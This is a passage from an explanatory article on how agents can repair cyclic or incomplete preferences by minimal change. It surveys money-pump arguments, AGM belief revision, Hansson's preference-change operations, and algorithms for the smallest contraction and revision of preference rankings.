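# Repairing inconsistent preferences by minimal change

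## Preference cycles, preference gaps and the idea of minimal change

A preference is an agent's comparative judgement of value, as when Anna prefers the train to the plane. Economists and philosophers usually consider all of an agent's comparisons over a set of options together and ask whether they are consistent. Since the 1990s, a small number of philosophers and logicians have studied how an agent should repair them when they are not. Most of them apply a principle from the theory of belief change, that the agent should restore consistency and otherwise change as little as possible.

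Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who has a sweet tooth but also wants to limit her sugar intake. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter coffee. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a preference cycle.

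Preferences can also have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She has no judgment about how the two losses compare, not even that they are equally bad.

The coffee drinker could escape her cycle by adopting one overriding goal, such as consuming as little sugar as possible. That would put the cups in order, but it would also change her preferences about cakes, wine and breakfast, which were already consistent. Or she could drop or reverse one of the three comparisons, whichever she minds losing least, and leave everything else alone. Whether an agent can always repair its cycles and gaps in this second way, by the smallest change acceptable under its present values, depends first on what counts as repaired.

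### Transitivity, acyclicity and completeness

Logicians usually start from a single relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B. Everything else follows from it:

- **Strict preference**, A ≻ B: A ≽ B, and not B ≽ A.
- **Indifference**, A ∼ B: both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.
- **Gap**: neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A.

Three properties then serve as standards of consistency, and they differ in strength.

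- **Transitivity**: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Acyclicity**: no chain of strict preferences A ≻ B ≻ … ≻ A returns to its start.
- **Completeness**: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so there are no gaps.

Transitivity of weak preference implies transitivity of strict preference and of indifference, and it rules out every cycle of strict preference. Acyclicity is a much weaker condition. Suppose a coffee drinker who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups, the first without sugar and each of the others one grain sweeter than the last. She cannot tell neighbouring cups apart, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her preferences are therefore not transitive, but they contain no cycle of strict preference.

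The size of a repair depends on whether the preferences must be acyclic or transitive. Suppose the drinker with the sweet tooth gives up only her preference for three lumps over one. She now prefers one lump to two and two to three, with a gap between one and three. Her preferences are acyclic, but transitivity also requires her to prefer one lump to three, the reverse of her original preference.

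Completeness is a separate requirement, and a less secure one. Someone who prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can choose among the five without ranking the other four against each other. Some gaps exist only because the agent hasn't thought about the options, and a little reflection would reveal a definite preference. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. The gap between losing the pyramids and losing the panda may never close, if the agent has no way to compare the two losses.

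### The money pump

The usual argument for repairing a preference cycle is that it can cost the agent money. Gustafsson opens with a story that he traces to a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gains prestige for only a little less money, but she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. She starts with A. The dean lets her swap A for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for a third $20. She wants each swap, but she ends up with A again and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

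The argument assumes that the options can be combined with money and that every preferred swap, whatever swaps came before it, is worth some positive sum to the agent. The dean cannot exploit a candidate who would never pay a cent to move from B to A. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however small, and that a low enough price will be less than that margin.

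Foresight is the harder objection. A candidate who knows that exactly three offers are coming can work backwards. At the last offer she would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A and $60 down. She would rather keep C, having paid $20. She therefore refuses the second offer and goes home with a contract she prefers to the one she walked in with. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard pump, and goes on to construct others that work against agents who use it. (He also has a pump against gaps, which rests on different premises.)

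One objection to cycles doesn't depend on the dean. If the coffee drinker is offered all three cups at once, she will prefer another cup to whichever one she takes, so her preferences give her no guidance. Critics reply that people have many preferences that never guide a choice, such as preferences about how a lottery turns out. And if guidance is all that matters, acyclicity is enough, because any finite set of options without a cycle contains at least one to which no other is preferred, even if the set has many preference gaps.

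These arguments give the agent a reason to leave the cycle, but no reason to drop one of the three comparisons rather than another. Theorists of belief change had already faced the same problem.

### AGM theory

Gärdenfors's *Belief Revision* starts with a database of four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. Then the bird turns out to be black. At least one of the four entries must be removed, and logic alone does not determine which.

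In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard treatment of this problem, known by their initials as AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026), the theory came partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms, as Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes.

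AGM theory represents an agent by a **belief set** K, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. Nobody has a mind like that. The philosopher Isaac Levi reads the set as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not the thought has occurred to her. Three operations act on it:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. The result may be contradictory.
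- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough else that p no longer follows from what remains.
- **Revision**, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever stands in the way of consistency.

Many operations would fit these descriptions, some of them absurd. The AGM authors therefore laid down postulates that a rational operation must satisfy. The main ones are these:

| Postulate | Giving up p | Taking on p |
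|---|---|---|
| Success | p is gone, unless it is a logical truth | p is among the new beliefs |
| Inclusion | no new belief comes in | nothing comes in beyond what simply adding p would bring |
| Vacuity | if the agent did not believe p, nothing changes | if p does not conflict with the old beliefs, simply add it |
| Consistency | (no counterpart) | the result is consistent, unless p contradicts itself |
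| Recovery | putting p back restores every old belief | (no counterpart) |

Two more requirements apply to both operations. The result must again be a belief set, and logically equivalent inputs must have the same effect. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) reduces the requirements for revision to three principles in order of priority. Success comes first, then consistency, then minimal change as far as the first two allow.

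Recovery is the most disputed postulate. It expresses minimal change for contraction by requiring that giving up a belief p removes so little that adding p back restores everything lost. But suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel. She gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any child. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery then requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for this was the novel.

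Revision needs no separate machinery, because contraction and expansion together produce it. This is the **Levi identity**:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To take on p, an agent first gives up its negation (contraction) and then adds p. In the swan case the new sentence is "the bird is not white", so the agent gives up "the bird is white" and then adds the new sentence.

Contraction is the hard part. Removing any one of the four sentences in the database stops the inference to "white", so "lose as little as possible", read literally, would mean removing one and keeping the other three. Alchourrón and Makinson proved that this policy goes badly wrong when applied to a full belief set, because learning that one bird is black leaves the agent with an opinion on everything. Someone who believes that the bird is white also believes the logical consequences "the bird is white or it will rain tomorrow"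 and "the bird is white or it will not rain tomorrow". Together these two imply that the bird is white, so at least one must go, and an edit that loses as little as possible removes only one. If the first is kept, adding that the bird is not white implies that it will rain tomorrow. If the second is kept, it implies that it will not. The same happens with every other question.

The opposite policy keeps only what all the candidate edits have in common. This removes too much, since after the revision the agent believes only that the bird is not white and what follows from that. The AGM solution lies between the two policies. A selection function picks the best candidates, and the agent keeps what those have in common. If giving up "all European swans are white" and giving up "the bird comes from Sweden" are equally good options and better than the other two, the agent gives up both sentences.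 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson called this operation partial meet contraction and proved that it satisfies the six contraction postulates and that no other operation does.

To choose among candidates, Gärdenfors appeals to "informational economy", the idea that information takes effort to acquire and should not be thrown away without need. He finds it difficult to measure exactly how much information a change loses, so he instead uses **entrenchment**, a ranking of sentences by how much they matter to the agent's inquiry and planning. The agent gives up the least entrenched sentences first. When she gives up p, she keeps another belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Since "p or q" amounts to "if not p, then still q", this means she keeps q if she is surer of it, even supposing p false, than she was of p.

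In the swan case, p is "the bird is white". The agent is far surer that Sweden is part of Europe, even if the bird is not white, than she was of the bird's colour, so she keeps that sentence. If she caught the bird herself in a Swedish lake and can recognise a swan, she also keeps the sentences that it is a swan and that it comes from Sweden. She has little reason to believe that all European swans are white even if this Swedish swan is not, so she gives up the generalisation. She then adds that the bird is not white. She may well keep the weaker claim that all European swans except this one are white, since it passes the test. An agent with different entrenchments would give up a different sentence. Scientists often keep a well-supported law and doubt a single observation, and someone who felt that way about swans would conclude that the bird in the trap is not a swan.

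Gärdenfors's postulates for entrenchment make the ranking transitive and imply that any two sentences are comparable. The ordering used to repair an inconsistent state therefore has no cycles or gaps. This causes little trouble for beliefs but may cause a good deal for preferences, because an agent who cannot rank the pyramids against the panda may be just as unable to rank her own comparisons by how reluctantly she would give them up. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz dropped the demand for comparability in 1991, but a contraction can then have several admissible outcomes.

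### The pattern carried over to preferences

To apply AGM theory to preferences, one replaces sentences about the world with sentences of the form "A is at least as good as B" and their logical combinations, though the fit is imperfect and the theory needs some changes. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares one such model, by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, with a Bayesian model by Richard Bradley, which describes the agent by numerical probabilities and degrees of desirability. The mathematics differs a great deal. Both models belong to a family that Grüne-Yanoff describes as consistency-preserving, and all models in it take the same three steps:

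1. A formal structure represents the agent's state of mind, under constraints such as transitivity.
2. A local change comes in, usually one new judgement that the agent has picked up from experience.
3. The structure adjusts so that it contains the new judgement, satisfies the constraints again, and otherwise stays as similar as possible to what it was.

Similarity comes last here too. For Grüne-Yanoff it has a say only after the new preference is in place and consistency is secure.

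His own example is a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan after sampling the menus again. She cannot add this preference to the other two, because the three would form a cycle. Three strict rankings contain the new preference: Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan; and Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. The last reverses all three of her original comparisons. Each of the others reverses two, including Afghan over Chinese, which she had already reversed herself. Minimal change therefore excludes the last ranking and leaves two that are equally close to her original ranking.

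The diner's preferences became inconsistent only when a new one was added, whereas the coffee drinker's formed a cycle from the beginning. Belief theorists have a separate operation, consolidation, for removing an inconsistency that is already there.

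## Hansson's rules for adding and removing a preference

Sven Ove Hansson built his model for cases like the diner's, in which a new preference conflicts with a consistent set of old ones. He published it in 1995 and reworked it in *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001). As in AGM theory, the agent's new state is a function of the old one and an input. The model does not represent time, and the state changes only in response to an input. Hansson thinks that models of this type suit databases extremely well and human minds "tolerably well".

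### Preference states

In this model a preference relation is a set of ordered pairs. The pair (A, B) belongs to the set exactly when A ≽ B. With A for Afghan, B for Bangladeshi and C for Chinese, the diner's original ranking consists of (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C). (Every relation also contains pairs like (A, A), which make no difference to what follows.)

A relation **validates** a sentence if the sentence is true of it. It validates "A ≽ B" if it contains (A, B), and it validates the negation of a sentence if it does not validate the sentence. "And" and "or" have their usual meanings.

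The rule for negation has the odd effect that a single relation settles every question. If it contains neither (A, B) nor (B, A), it validates "A is not at least as good as B" and "B is not at least as good as A". That fits a diner who has thought about the two cuisines and concluded that neither is at least as good as the other, but not one who hasn't made up her mind. Hansson therefore represents the agent by a set of relations, the **preference state**, which validates a sentence only if every relation in it does. Adding relations to a state can only reduce the set of sentences it validates. If the diner's state consists of one relation with Afghan over Bangladeshi and another with Bangladeshi over Afghan, she holds that one of them is better, but she doesn't hold that Afghan is better or that Bangladeshi is.

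Hansson also requires the state to obey a chosen set of rationality postulates, such as transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists several candidates from a survey chapter that Hansson published in 2001. They include acyclicity and a principle that combines indifference with preference: if A ∼ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. The coffee drinker who dislikes sugar violates this plausible-sounding principle if she notices only differences of ten grains or more. She is indifferent between a cup with five grains and a cup with none, and she prefers none to twelve, yet she is indifferent between five and twelve. She satisfies a weaker principle on the list: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then any further option D is either worse than A or better than C.

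Hansson's minimum requirements on preferences include neither completeness nor full transitivity, because comparing options takes effort. A review of *The Structure of Values and Norms* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a shopper who has tried three of the ten brands of ketchup on the shelf and buys the one she likes best of those. She might like a fourth brand more, but the likely gain doesn't justify the trouble of finding out. In his review of the book, signed Till Gruene, Grüne-Yanoff points out that weighing gain against trouble is itself an evaluation, so the justification never ends if the standards for evaluations always need a further evaluation to justify them.

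### The four operations

Hansson distinguishes four kinds of change:

- **Revision**: the agent takes on a preference sentence, such as "Chinese is better than Afghan".
- **Contraction**: the agent stops holding a preference sentence.
- **Addition**: a new option joins those under comparison.
- **Subtraction**: an option drops out.

Hansson treats every other change as a sequence of these four operations. In a review, Grüne-Yanoff doubts that this covers every change. When someone changes a belief, the new information is usually both the cause of the change and the input to the model. Preferences can also change because of social pressure or physical condition, and the input then includes only the result, not the cause. Some influences may not produce a result that the model can take as input. For example, a friend who tells the diner to "loosen up" may make her less strict about consistency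 without changing any particular comparison, and none of the operations represents that.

### Revision

To revise by a sentence, the agent moves to the relations that validate the sentence, obey the postulates and are otherwise as similar as possible to those in the old state. Similarity depends on the **symmetric difference** between two relations, the set of ordered pairs that belong to exactly one of them. The pair-count distance is the number of pairs in this set. Reversing a strict preference produces a distance of two, because it removes one pair and adds the reverse pair. Dropping the preference and leaving a gap produces a distance of one, as does weakening it to indifference.

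The input also comes with a **priority index**, a list of options that the change has loosened. Comparisons between two options that are not on the list are protected, so the agent changes them last. The rule has two steps:

1. Find the candidates that differ least from the old relation on the protected comparisons.
2. If several do equally well, choose among them by the difference over all comparisons.

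(In one sentence Grüne-Yanoff describes the listed preferences as those to be changed last, but the rule he states beside it gives priority to the preferences that are not on the list.)

In the restaurant example, assume for now that the postulates demand a complete and transitive ranking and that the diner has loosened nothing in particular. The three strict rankings that contain her new preference lie at these distances from the old one:

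| New ranking | Pairs that differ from the old ranking | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | (A, C), (C, A), (B, C), (C, B) | 4 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | (A, C), (C, A), (A, B), (B, A) | 4 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | all six | 6 |

Rankings with ties have five or more differences. The rule excludes the ranking Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan on any measure that Grüne-Yanoff's definition allows. The definition requires only that a set of differences measure larger than every set it properly contains, and that ranking's six pairs contain each of the sets of four. The tie between the other two rankings depends on counting pairs, because a measure that gave extra weight to the comparison between Afghan and Bangladeshi food would break it.

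The number of rankings tied for closest to the old one grows with the number of options. Grüne-Yanoff mentions that his favourite lunch spot has 23 items on its menu. Suppose a regular there ranks all of them strictly, then comes to prefer the last dish to the first. Twenty-one dishes lie between the two, and 22 rankings are equally close to the old one, each reversing 22 of the 253 pairwise comparisons. One moves the bottom dish to the top, another moves the top dish to the bottom, and the rest move both dishes so that the old bottom dish sits just above the old top dish, somewhere in between.

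Because a preference state can contain several relations, the diner can keep both of the closest rankings. The resulting state is consistent, but she loses both of the old preferences she was trying to save, because the rankings disagree about Afghan and Bangladeshi and about Bangladeshi and Chinese. She keeps only the new preference for Chinese over Afghan and the conclusion that Bangladeshi doesn't rank between them. AGM theory has the same problem when an agent keeps only what all the candidate edits have in common. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, also find a drawback to distance-based operators, in their case a mismatch between the formats of input and output.

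Hansson's revision shares several features with its AGM counterpart, and they follow from the construction. The agent ends up holding the new preference if the postulates allow it, and her new state obeys the postulates. If she already held the preference, nothing changes, because the old state is at distance zero from itself. She can also adopt several preferences at once by revising with a single sentence that joins them with "and".

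### How the priority index breaks the tie

If the diner changed her mind because of a new taste for Chinese food, she loosens Chinese, which leaves the comparison between Afghan and Bangladeshi protected. Only one of the three rankings preserves it, so she ends with Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If she has instead grown tired of Afghan food, she loosens Afghan. This protects Bangladeshi over Chinese, which only the ranking Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan preserves. Loosening Bangladeshi doesn't help, since it protects only the comparison she has just changed, which is the same in all three rankings. Loosening both Chinese and Afghan doesn't help either, since it leaves nothing protected.

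The index works here because the diner knows which of the two cuisines she has changed her mind about, which the preference for Chinese over Afghan doesn't express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recommends much the same device. In its example, a person who ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C grows tired of A and starts to like C better than A. The entry gives C, A, B and C, B, A as possible new rankings, and notes that specifying C as the only brand to move yields C, A, B.

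The mustard story also shows a limit of the index. If the person has both tired of A and warmed to C, then C, B, A seems a natural ranking for her to end up with, but no choice of loosened brands can produce it. Loosening both A and C leaves no comparison protected, and the count over all comparisons then rules out the full reversal, as before. To reach that ranking, she has to take on the fuller input "C is better than B, and B is better than A".

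Grüne-Yanoff gives an example in which a reason links two comparisons. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar and both have a Pakistani chef, while the Chinese one is different. Then coming to prefer Chinese to Afghan may be a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi too. He concludes that the most coherent ranking here is Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, which the rule excludes, and that Hansson's index can't express conditions of the form "if this comparison changes, that one must change as well". He is right about the index, but the similarity of the two restaurants gives the diner no reason to reverse her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi. The ranking Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi keeps that preference and puts Chinese above both, and it is one of the two rankings the rule allows.

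### The effect of gaps

So far the diner has had to rank every pair of options. If the postulates require transitivity but allow gaps, there is a third candidate at distance 4. She can replace Afghan over Chinese with its reverse and drop both of her other preferences, leaving Bangladeshi unranked against either. Dropping two preferences changes two pairs, the same as reversing one. If the postulates require only acyclicity, changing three pairs is enough. She makes the same replacement, which changes two pairs, and then either drops one of her other preferences or weakens it to indifference. This gives four equally small repairs, so requiring only acyclicity makes the smallest change smaller but not unique.

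An agent who starts with a gap may avoid the problem. Grüne-Yanoff compares two agents who prefer A to B and B to C. One also prefers A to C, while the other has a gap there and need only avoid cycles. Both come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The agent with the gap only has to reverse these two preferences, and she still has no view about A and C. The agent without the gap ranks A, C, B after her first change, so adding B over A would complete a cycle. She could avoid it by switching to B, A, C or C, B, A, which are equally close on Grüne-Yanoff's account.

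He takes this as evidence that models should represent gaps, since giving up a preference that the agent never held requires no change. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because he considers only complete rankings for the second agent. If she too were allowed gaps and had only to avoid cycles, she could drop A over C, for a total of three pairs changed instead of four, and would then hold the same preferences as the first agent. Dropping C over B would also change three pairs in total, so she would still face a tie.

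### Contraction

AGM theory starts with contraction and derives revision from it using the Levi identity. Hansson starts with revision and derives contraction from it, because of the rule for negation. Suppose the diner wants to stop preferring Afghan to Chinese. If she deletes the pair (A, C) from her relation, then by that rule the relation validates "Afghan is not at least as good as Chinese". She would have replaced her opinion with another, when she only wanted to give it up.

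Hansson's solution is to open the state to the negation of the sentence. The agent works out what her state would be if she revised by the negation, and then adds those relations to the ones she already has:

contracted state = old state together with (old state revised by ¬α)

The old relations validate α and the new ones validate ¬α, so the combined state validates neither. The agent therefore has no opinion on α, which is the aim of contraction.

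Suppose that the postulates require transitivity and allow gaps, and that the diner again starts with the ranking Afghan, Bangladeshi, Chinese. To deny that Afghan is better than Chinese with the smallest change, she must remove (A, C) and one of the two pairs that would bring it back. Two relations do this at distance 2, one containing only (A, B) and the other only (B, C). The contracted state consists of these two relations and the original ranking. She therefore no longer holds that Afghan is better than Bangladeshi, or that Bangladeshi is better than Chinese, though she does hold that at least one of these is true. If she again uses the index, this time to loosen Chinese, her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi is protected.

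Three of the AGM postulates for contraction follow almost immediately. The agent gives up the sentence, unless the postulates themselves imply it. She gains no opinions, since adding relations to a state can only reduce what it validates. If she didn't hold the sentence, some relation in her state already validates its negation, so nothing changes.

Recovery, the disputed postulate that putting a sentence back restores everything lost with it, also holds. The contracted state still includes the original ranking, the only one of the three relations in which Afghan is better than Chinese. So when the diner adopts that preference again, the original ranking is at distance zero, and she regains all three of her old preferences. Until then, she holds the strange conditional opinion that if Afghan is better than Chinese, then Afghan is better than Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi is better than Chinese.

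Grüne-Yanoff's review argues that recovery is too strict. In his example, an agent with the ranking A, B, C drops her preference for A over C, and to stay transitive she also drops B over C, or A over B, or both. Later she comes to prefer A to C again. If she had kept only A over B, she should now prefer A to B and A to C, but nothing obliges her to prefer B to C. The objection seems sound. The diner may have lost her taste for Afghan food and regained it for a different reason, which needn't tell her anything about Bangladeshi food. Similarly, the reader shouldn't go back to believing in the novel's two children when she learns that Cleopatra had a child. Hansson's general view is that a convincing counterexample is not always enough reason to abandon a model. If avoiding it would make the model too complicated, one may go on using the model and bear its weakness in mind. He might not say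 this about recovery, since AGM theorists have contraction operations that don't satisfy it.

### Adding and removing an option

Subtraction is the simplest of the four operations. When the Bangladeshi restaurant closes, the diner removes every pair that contains it, and her preference for Afghan over Chinese remains. If she had preferred Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese but had not ranked Afghan against Chinese, the closure would have left her with no preferences.

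Whether the remaining preferences are still acceptable depends on the postulates. Transitivity, acyclicity and completeness survive the loss of an option, because if they hold for a set of options, they also hold for any smaller set drawn from it. Other requirements can fail. Suppose the only requirement is that some option be at least as good as all the others. A shopper who prefers ketchup A to B and C, and has never compared B with C, meets it until A is sold out. She then needs a new comparison, which subtraction doesn't supply. Grüne-Yanoff's review notes that a shopper who expects A to sell out has a reason to compare B and C in advance.

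Adding an alternative keeps the old comparisons and introduces no preference about the new one. Suppose a Danish restaurant opens, and the postulates require a strict and complete ranking. Danish could take any of four places in the order Afghan, Bangladeshi, Chinese, so the new state contains four relations. They agree on the three old comparisons, but agree about Danish food only on what transitivity implies, such as that if Danish is better than Afghan, it is also better than Chinese. The diner then eats there and decides that she prefers it to Bangladeshi. This is an ordinary revision, which leaves two relations, with Danish either above Afghan or just below it.

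Discovering an option sometimes appears to overturn old preferences too. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe a woman who has never heard of turmeric and prefers fish to soup. She eats a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and finds that she prefers soup with turmeric to fish with or without it. They argue that she has revised her old preference for fish over soup as well as extending it. In Hansson's model, whether she has revised it depends on what the options were. If "soup" meant soup of any kind, she must revise her preference. If it meant the plain soups she knew, then soup with turmeric is a new option that she ranks at the top, and she still prefers fish to plain soup.

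Cadilhac and colleagues credit Hansson with allowing for options the agent had not known about, which several other models of preference change do not. They mainly object that his model leaves out beliefs. The woman may prefer fish to meat only because she believes it will lower her cholesterol. If she learns that it won't, she has a reason to change that preference, but Hansson's model can represent the change only once someone supplies the new preference as an input.

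## Computing the smallest edit and choosing between ties

Hansson's model lets an agent hold any logical combination of comparisons, including conditional opinions that nobody would state. *Efficient minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan, 2018) uses a simpler model in which the smallest edit is easy to compute. It represents an agent's preferences as a set of plain comparisons, without "and", "or" or "not". Each comparison takes one of three forms: A is better than B, A and B are equally good, or A and B are incomparable. The set also contains whatever follows from it by a few rules, chiefly the transitivity of strict preference and of indifference.

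They leave out rules that combine indifference with preference, partly because they have no efficient algorithm for them and partly because they doubt that such rules are always reasonable. For example, someone may like ice cream and sorbet equally as desserts and prefer fruit salad to ice cream for health reasons, without knowing how healthy sorbet is.

Deleting a comparison from this set leaves the agent without a view on it, so contraction does not have to go through revision as it did in Hansson's model.

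### The smallest contraction

A **minimal contraction** by a comparison p removes the smallest number of the agent's comparisons needed so that p no longer follows from the rest.

In the paper's example, Alice ranks apple over pear, pear over orange, and orange over banana, which gives six comparisons in all. She then learns that the health benefits of bananas far outweigh those of apples and comes to prefer bananas, so she must first give up apple over banana. Deleting only that comparison is not enough, because it still follows from apple over pear and pear over banana, and also from apple over orange and orange over banana. These two pairs have no comparison in common, so she must also delete one comparison from each, making three deletions in total.

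The same reasoning gives a general formula:

cost of giving up A ≻ B = (number of options the agent ranks between A and B) + 1

To stop preferring A to B, an agent must delete that comparison and, for each option C ranked between them, at least one of A over C and C over B, because those two together imply A over B. Deleting C over B for every such C achieves this minimum, since none of the deleted comparisons can be inferred from the ones that remain. Suppose Alice gives up her preference for apple over banana, and she ranks pear between them. Pear over banana could return only through a fruit that she ranks below pear and above banana. Any such fruit also lies between apple and banana, so she has already deleted her preference for it over banana.

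Removing an indifference takes more changes. Someone who likes five teas equally and stops being indifferent between two of them has to take one of those two out of the group. That removes its links to the other four, and each link counts once in each direction, so the edit makes eight changes.

The algorithm for giving up A ≻ B follows the proof:

1. List the options worse than A and the options better than B.
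2. For every option on both lists, delete its advantage over B.
3. Delete A ≻ B.

Neither list can be longer than the set of options, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of options.

Alechina and colleagues also characterise minimal contraction by six postulates. Five are the AGM requirements: closure under consequence, inclusion, vacuity, success and the irrelevance of wording. The sixth replaces recovery and requires the number of comparisons lost to equal the minimum given by the formula. They prove that an operation satisfies all six exactly when it is a minimal contraction. This result gives only limited support to minimal change, because the sixth postulate already requires the smallest possible loss.

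Recovery fails here. If Alice deletes her preference for apples over the other three fruits and later comes to prefer apples to bananas again, she doesn't regain her preference for apples over pears. Grüne-Yanoff asked for this behaviour in his objection to Hansson's contraction.

### Equally small contractions

The formula gives the number of comparisons Alice loses but not which ones. She can lose only three comparisons in three different ways. The last column of the table shows her ranking after she adds the preference for banana over apple, following the Levi identity.

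| Given up, besides apple over banana | Kept | Ranking after adding banana over apple |
|---|---|---|
| apple over pear, apple over orange | pear over orange, pear over banana, orange over banana | pear, orange, banana, apple |
| pear over banana, orange over banana | apple over pear, apple over orange, pear over orange | banana, apple, pear, orange |
| apple over pear, orange over banana | apple over orange, pear over orange, pear over banana | pear, banana, apple, orange |

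In a strict ranking, the number of smallest contractions is one more than the number of options between the two options in question. This matches the 22 closest rankings of the lunch regular's 23 dishes.

The algorithm always returns the contraction in the second row, so banana rises to the top. Alechina and colleagues point out that for a single contraction, the choice doesn't affect the number of comparisons removed. However, it determines Alice's favourite fruit, which is pears in two of the cases and bananas in the other. The news was as much about apples as about bananas, so she might reasonably have moved apples down instead.

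The third contraction in the table comes from *Contracting preference relations for database applications* (Mindolin and Chomicki, 2009), which works through the same chain of four options. The paper uses a weaker definition of minimality, requiring only that the agent could not have kept any comparison she gave up without giving up another. This definition allows a fourth contraction, in which Alice keeps only apple over pear and orange over banana. She loses four comparisons, but restoring any of them would bring back apple over banana.

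Mindolin and Chomicki consider databases that use a shopper's preferences to pick out the best products, and they suggest two ways for the shopper to settle ties. The system can choose any minimal contraction, show her which products now come out best, and let her undo the change if she dislikes the result. Or it can remove every comparison that at least one minimal contraction would remove. For Alice that means all six comparisons, so she would have to protect some of them in advance. If she protects pear over banana and orange over banana, only the contraction in the first row remains.

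### Giving up several comparisons at once

The linear-time algorithm handles one comparison. If Alice has to give up several, running it once for each can remove more than necessary.

Giving up several comparisons together can require fewer deletions than giving them up separately, even when they fall into groups with no options in common. Alechina and colleagues treat this case as easy, and say that the agent can deal with the groups one at a time, in any order, and add up the deletions. Alice's ranking is a counterexample. Suppose she must give up apple over orange and pear over banana. Each requires two deletions on its own, so by their method the total should be four. But pear over orange is a step in both the argument from apple to orange by way of pear and the argument from pear to banana by way of orange. Deleting it breaks both arguments, so she loses only three comparisons in total.

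They prove that finding the smallest contraction is NP-hard in the general case, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof shows that a fast method for contraction would also solve multicut, a problem already known to be hard. Given a network of points joined by lines and a list of pairs of points, the task in multicut is to cut the fewest lines so that no path connects any listed pair. Multicut remains hard even if every point starts out joined to every other.

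A multicut problem becomes a contraction problem if each point is an option, the agent is indifferent between all the options, and the listed pairs are the indifferences she must give up. Because indifference is transitive, she remains committed to indifference between two options as long as a chain of indifferences connects them. So the smallest contraction deletes exactly the lines in the smallest multicut.

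A diner faces this problem if she likes thirty dishes equally and then loses her indifference on forty particular pairs. She must divide the dishes into groups so that no listed pair shares a group, while losing as few indifferences as possible. Moving a dish to another group may separate one pair but reunite another, so she can't settle the pairs one by one. The paper sketches the same proof for "at least as good as". Neither proof covers a set of only strict preferences, such as Alice's.

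### Returning all the closest rankings

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, lists selection functions, entrenchment and distance as ways to choose among candidate repairs. Haret and Wallner build one model of preference revision on distance and another on something close to entrenchment. In both models, the candidates for the agent's new preferences are strict rankings of all the options.

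They call an operator **irresolute** if it may return several rankings. Their postulates for irresolute revision adapt those of AGM:

1. Every ranking returned fits the new information.
2. If the new information is compatible with the old preferences, the agent keeps both and changes nothing else.
3. If the new information is consistent, so is the result.
4. Wording makes no difference.
5. Suppose some of the rankings returned for one piece of information also fit a second piece. Then revising by both pieces together returns exactly those rankings. (Haret and Wallner split this into two postulates, one for each direction.)

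They prove that an operator satisfies the postulates exactly when it returns the highest rankings that fit the new information, under a complete and transitive ordering of all the rankings. The old preferences determine this ordering, and the rankings that fit them must be at the top. Counting reversed pairs gives such an ordering. Under this ordering, when Alice comes to prefer bananas to apples, the operator returns the three rankings in the last column of the table above.

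No single list of preferences describes exactly those three rankings. They agree only on banana over apple and pear over orange, and three other rankings also satisfy both preferences, including banana, pear, apple, orange, which reverses four of Alice's old comparisons. If she writes down what the closest rankings have in common, she also allows rankings that are further away. Otherwise, her new preferences no longer have the form that the operator takes as input, so it is unclear how to revise them again.

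Haret and Wallner prove that this affects every distance that meets four conditions. The distance between two rankings must be the same in both directions and must not depend on the names of the options. If one ranking reverses more pairs of the original than another does, it must be farther from the original. The distance must also depend only on the stretch where the two rankings differ.

One exception to the theorem is the measure that treats all rankings other than the old one as equally distant from it. When new information conflicts with her old preferences, an agent using this measure discards all of them and keeps only the new ones, which hardly counts as minimal change. The paper conjectures that no other irresolute operator avoids the problem.

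### Returning one ranking

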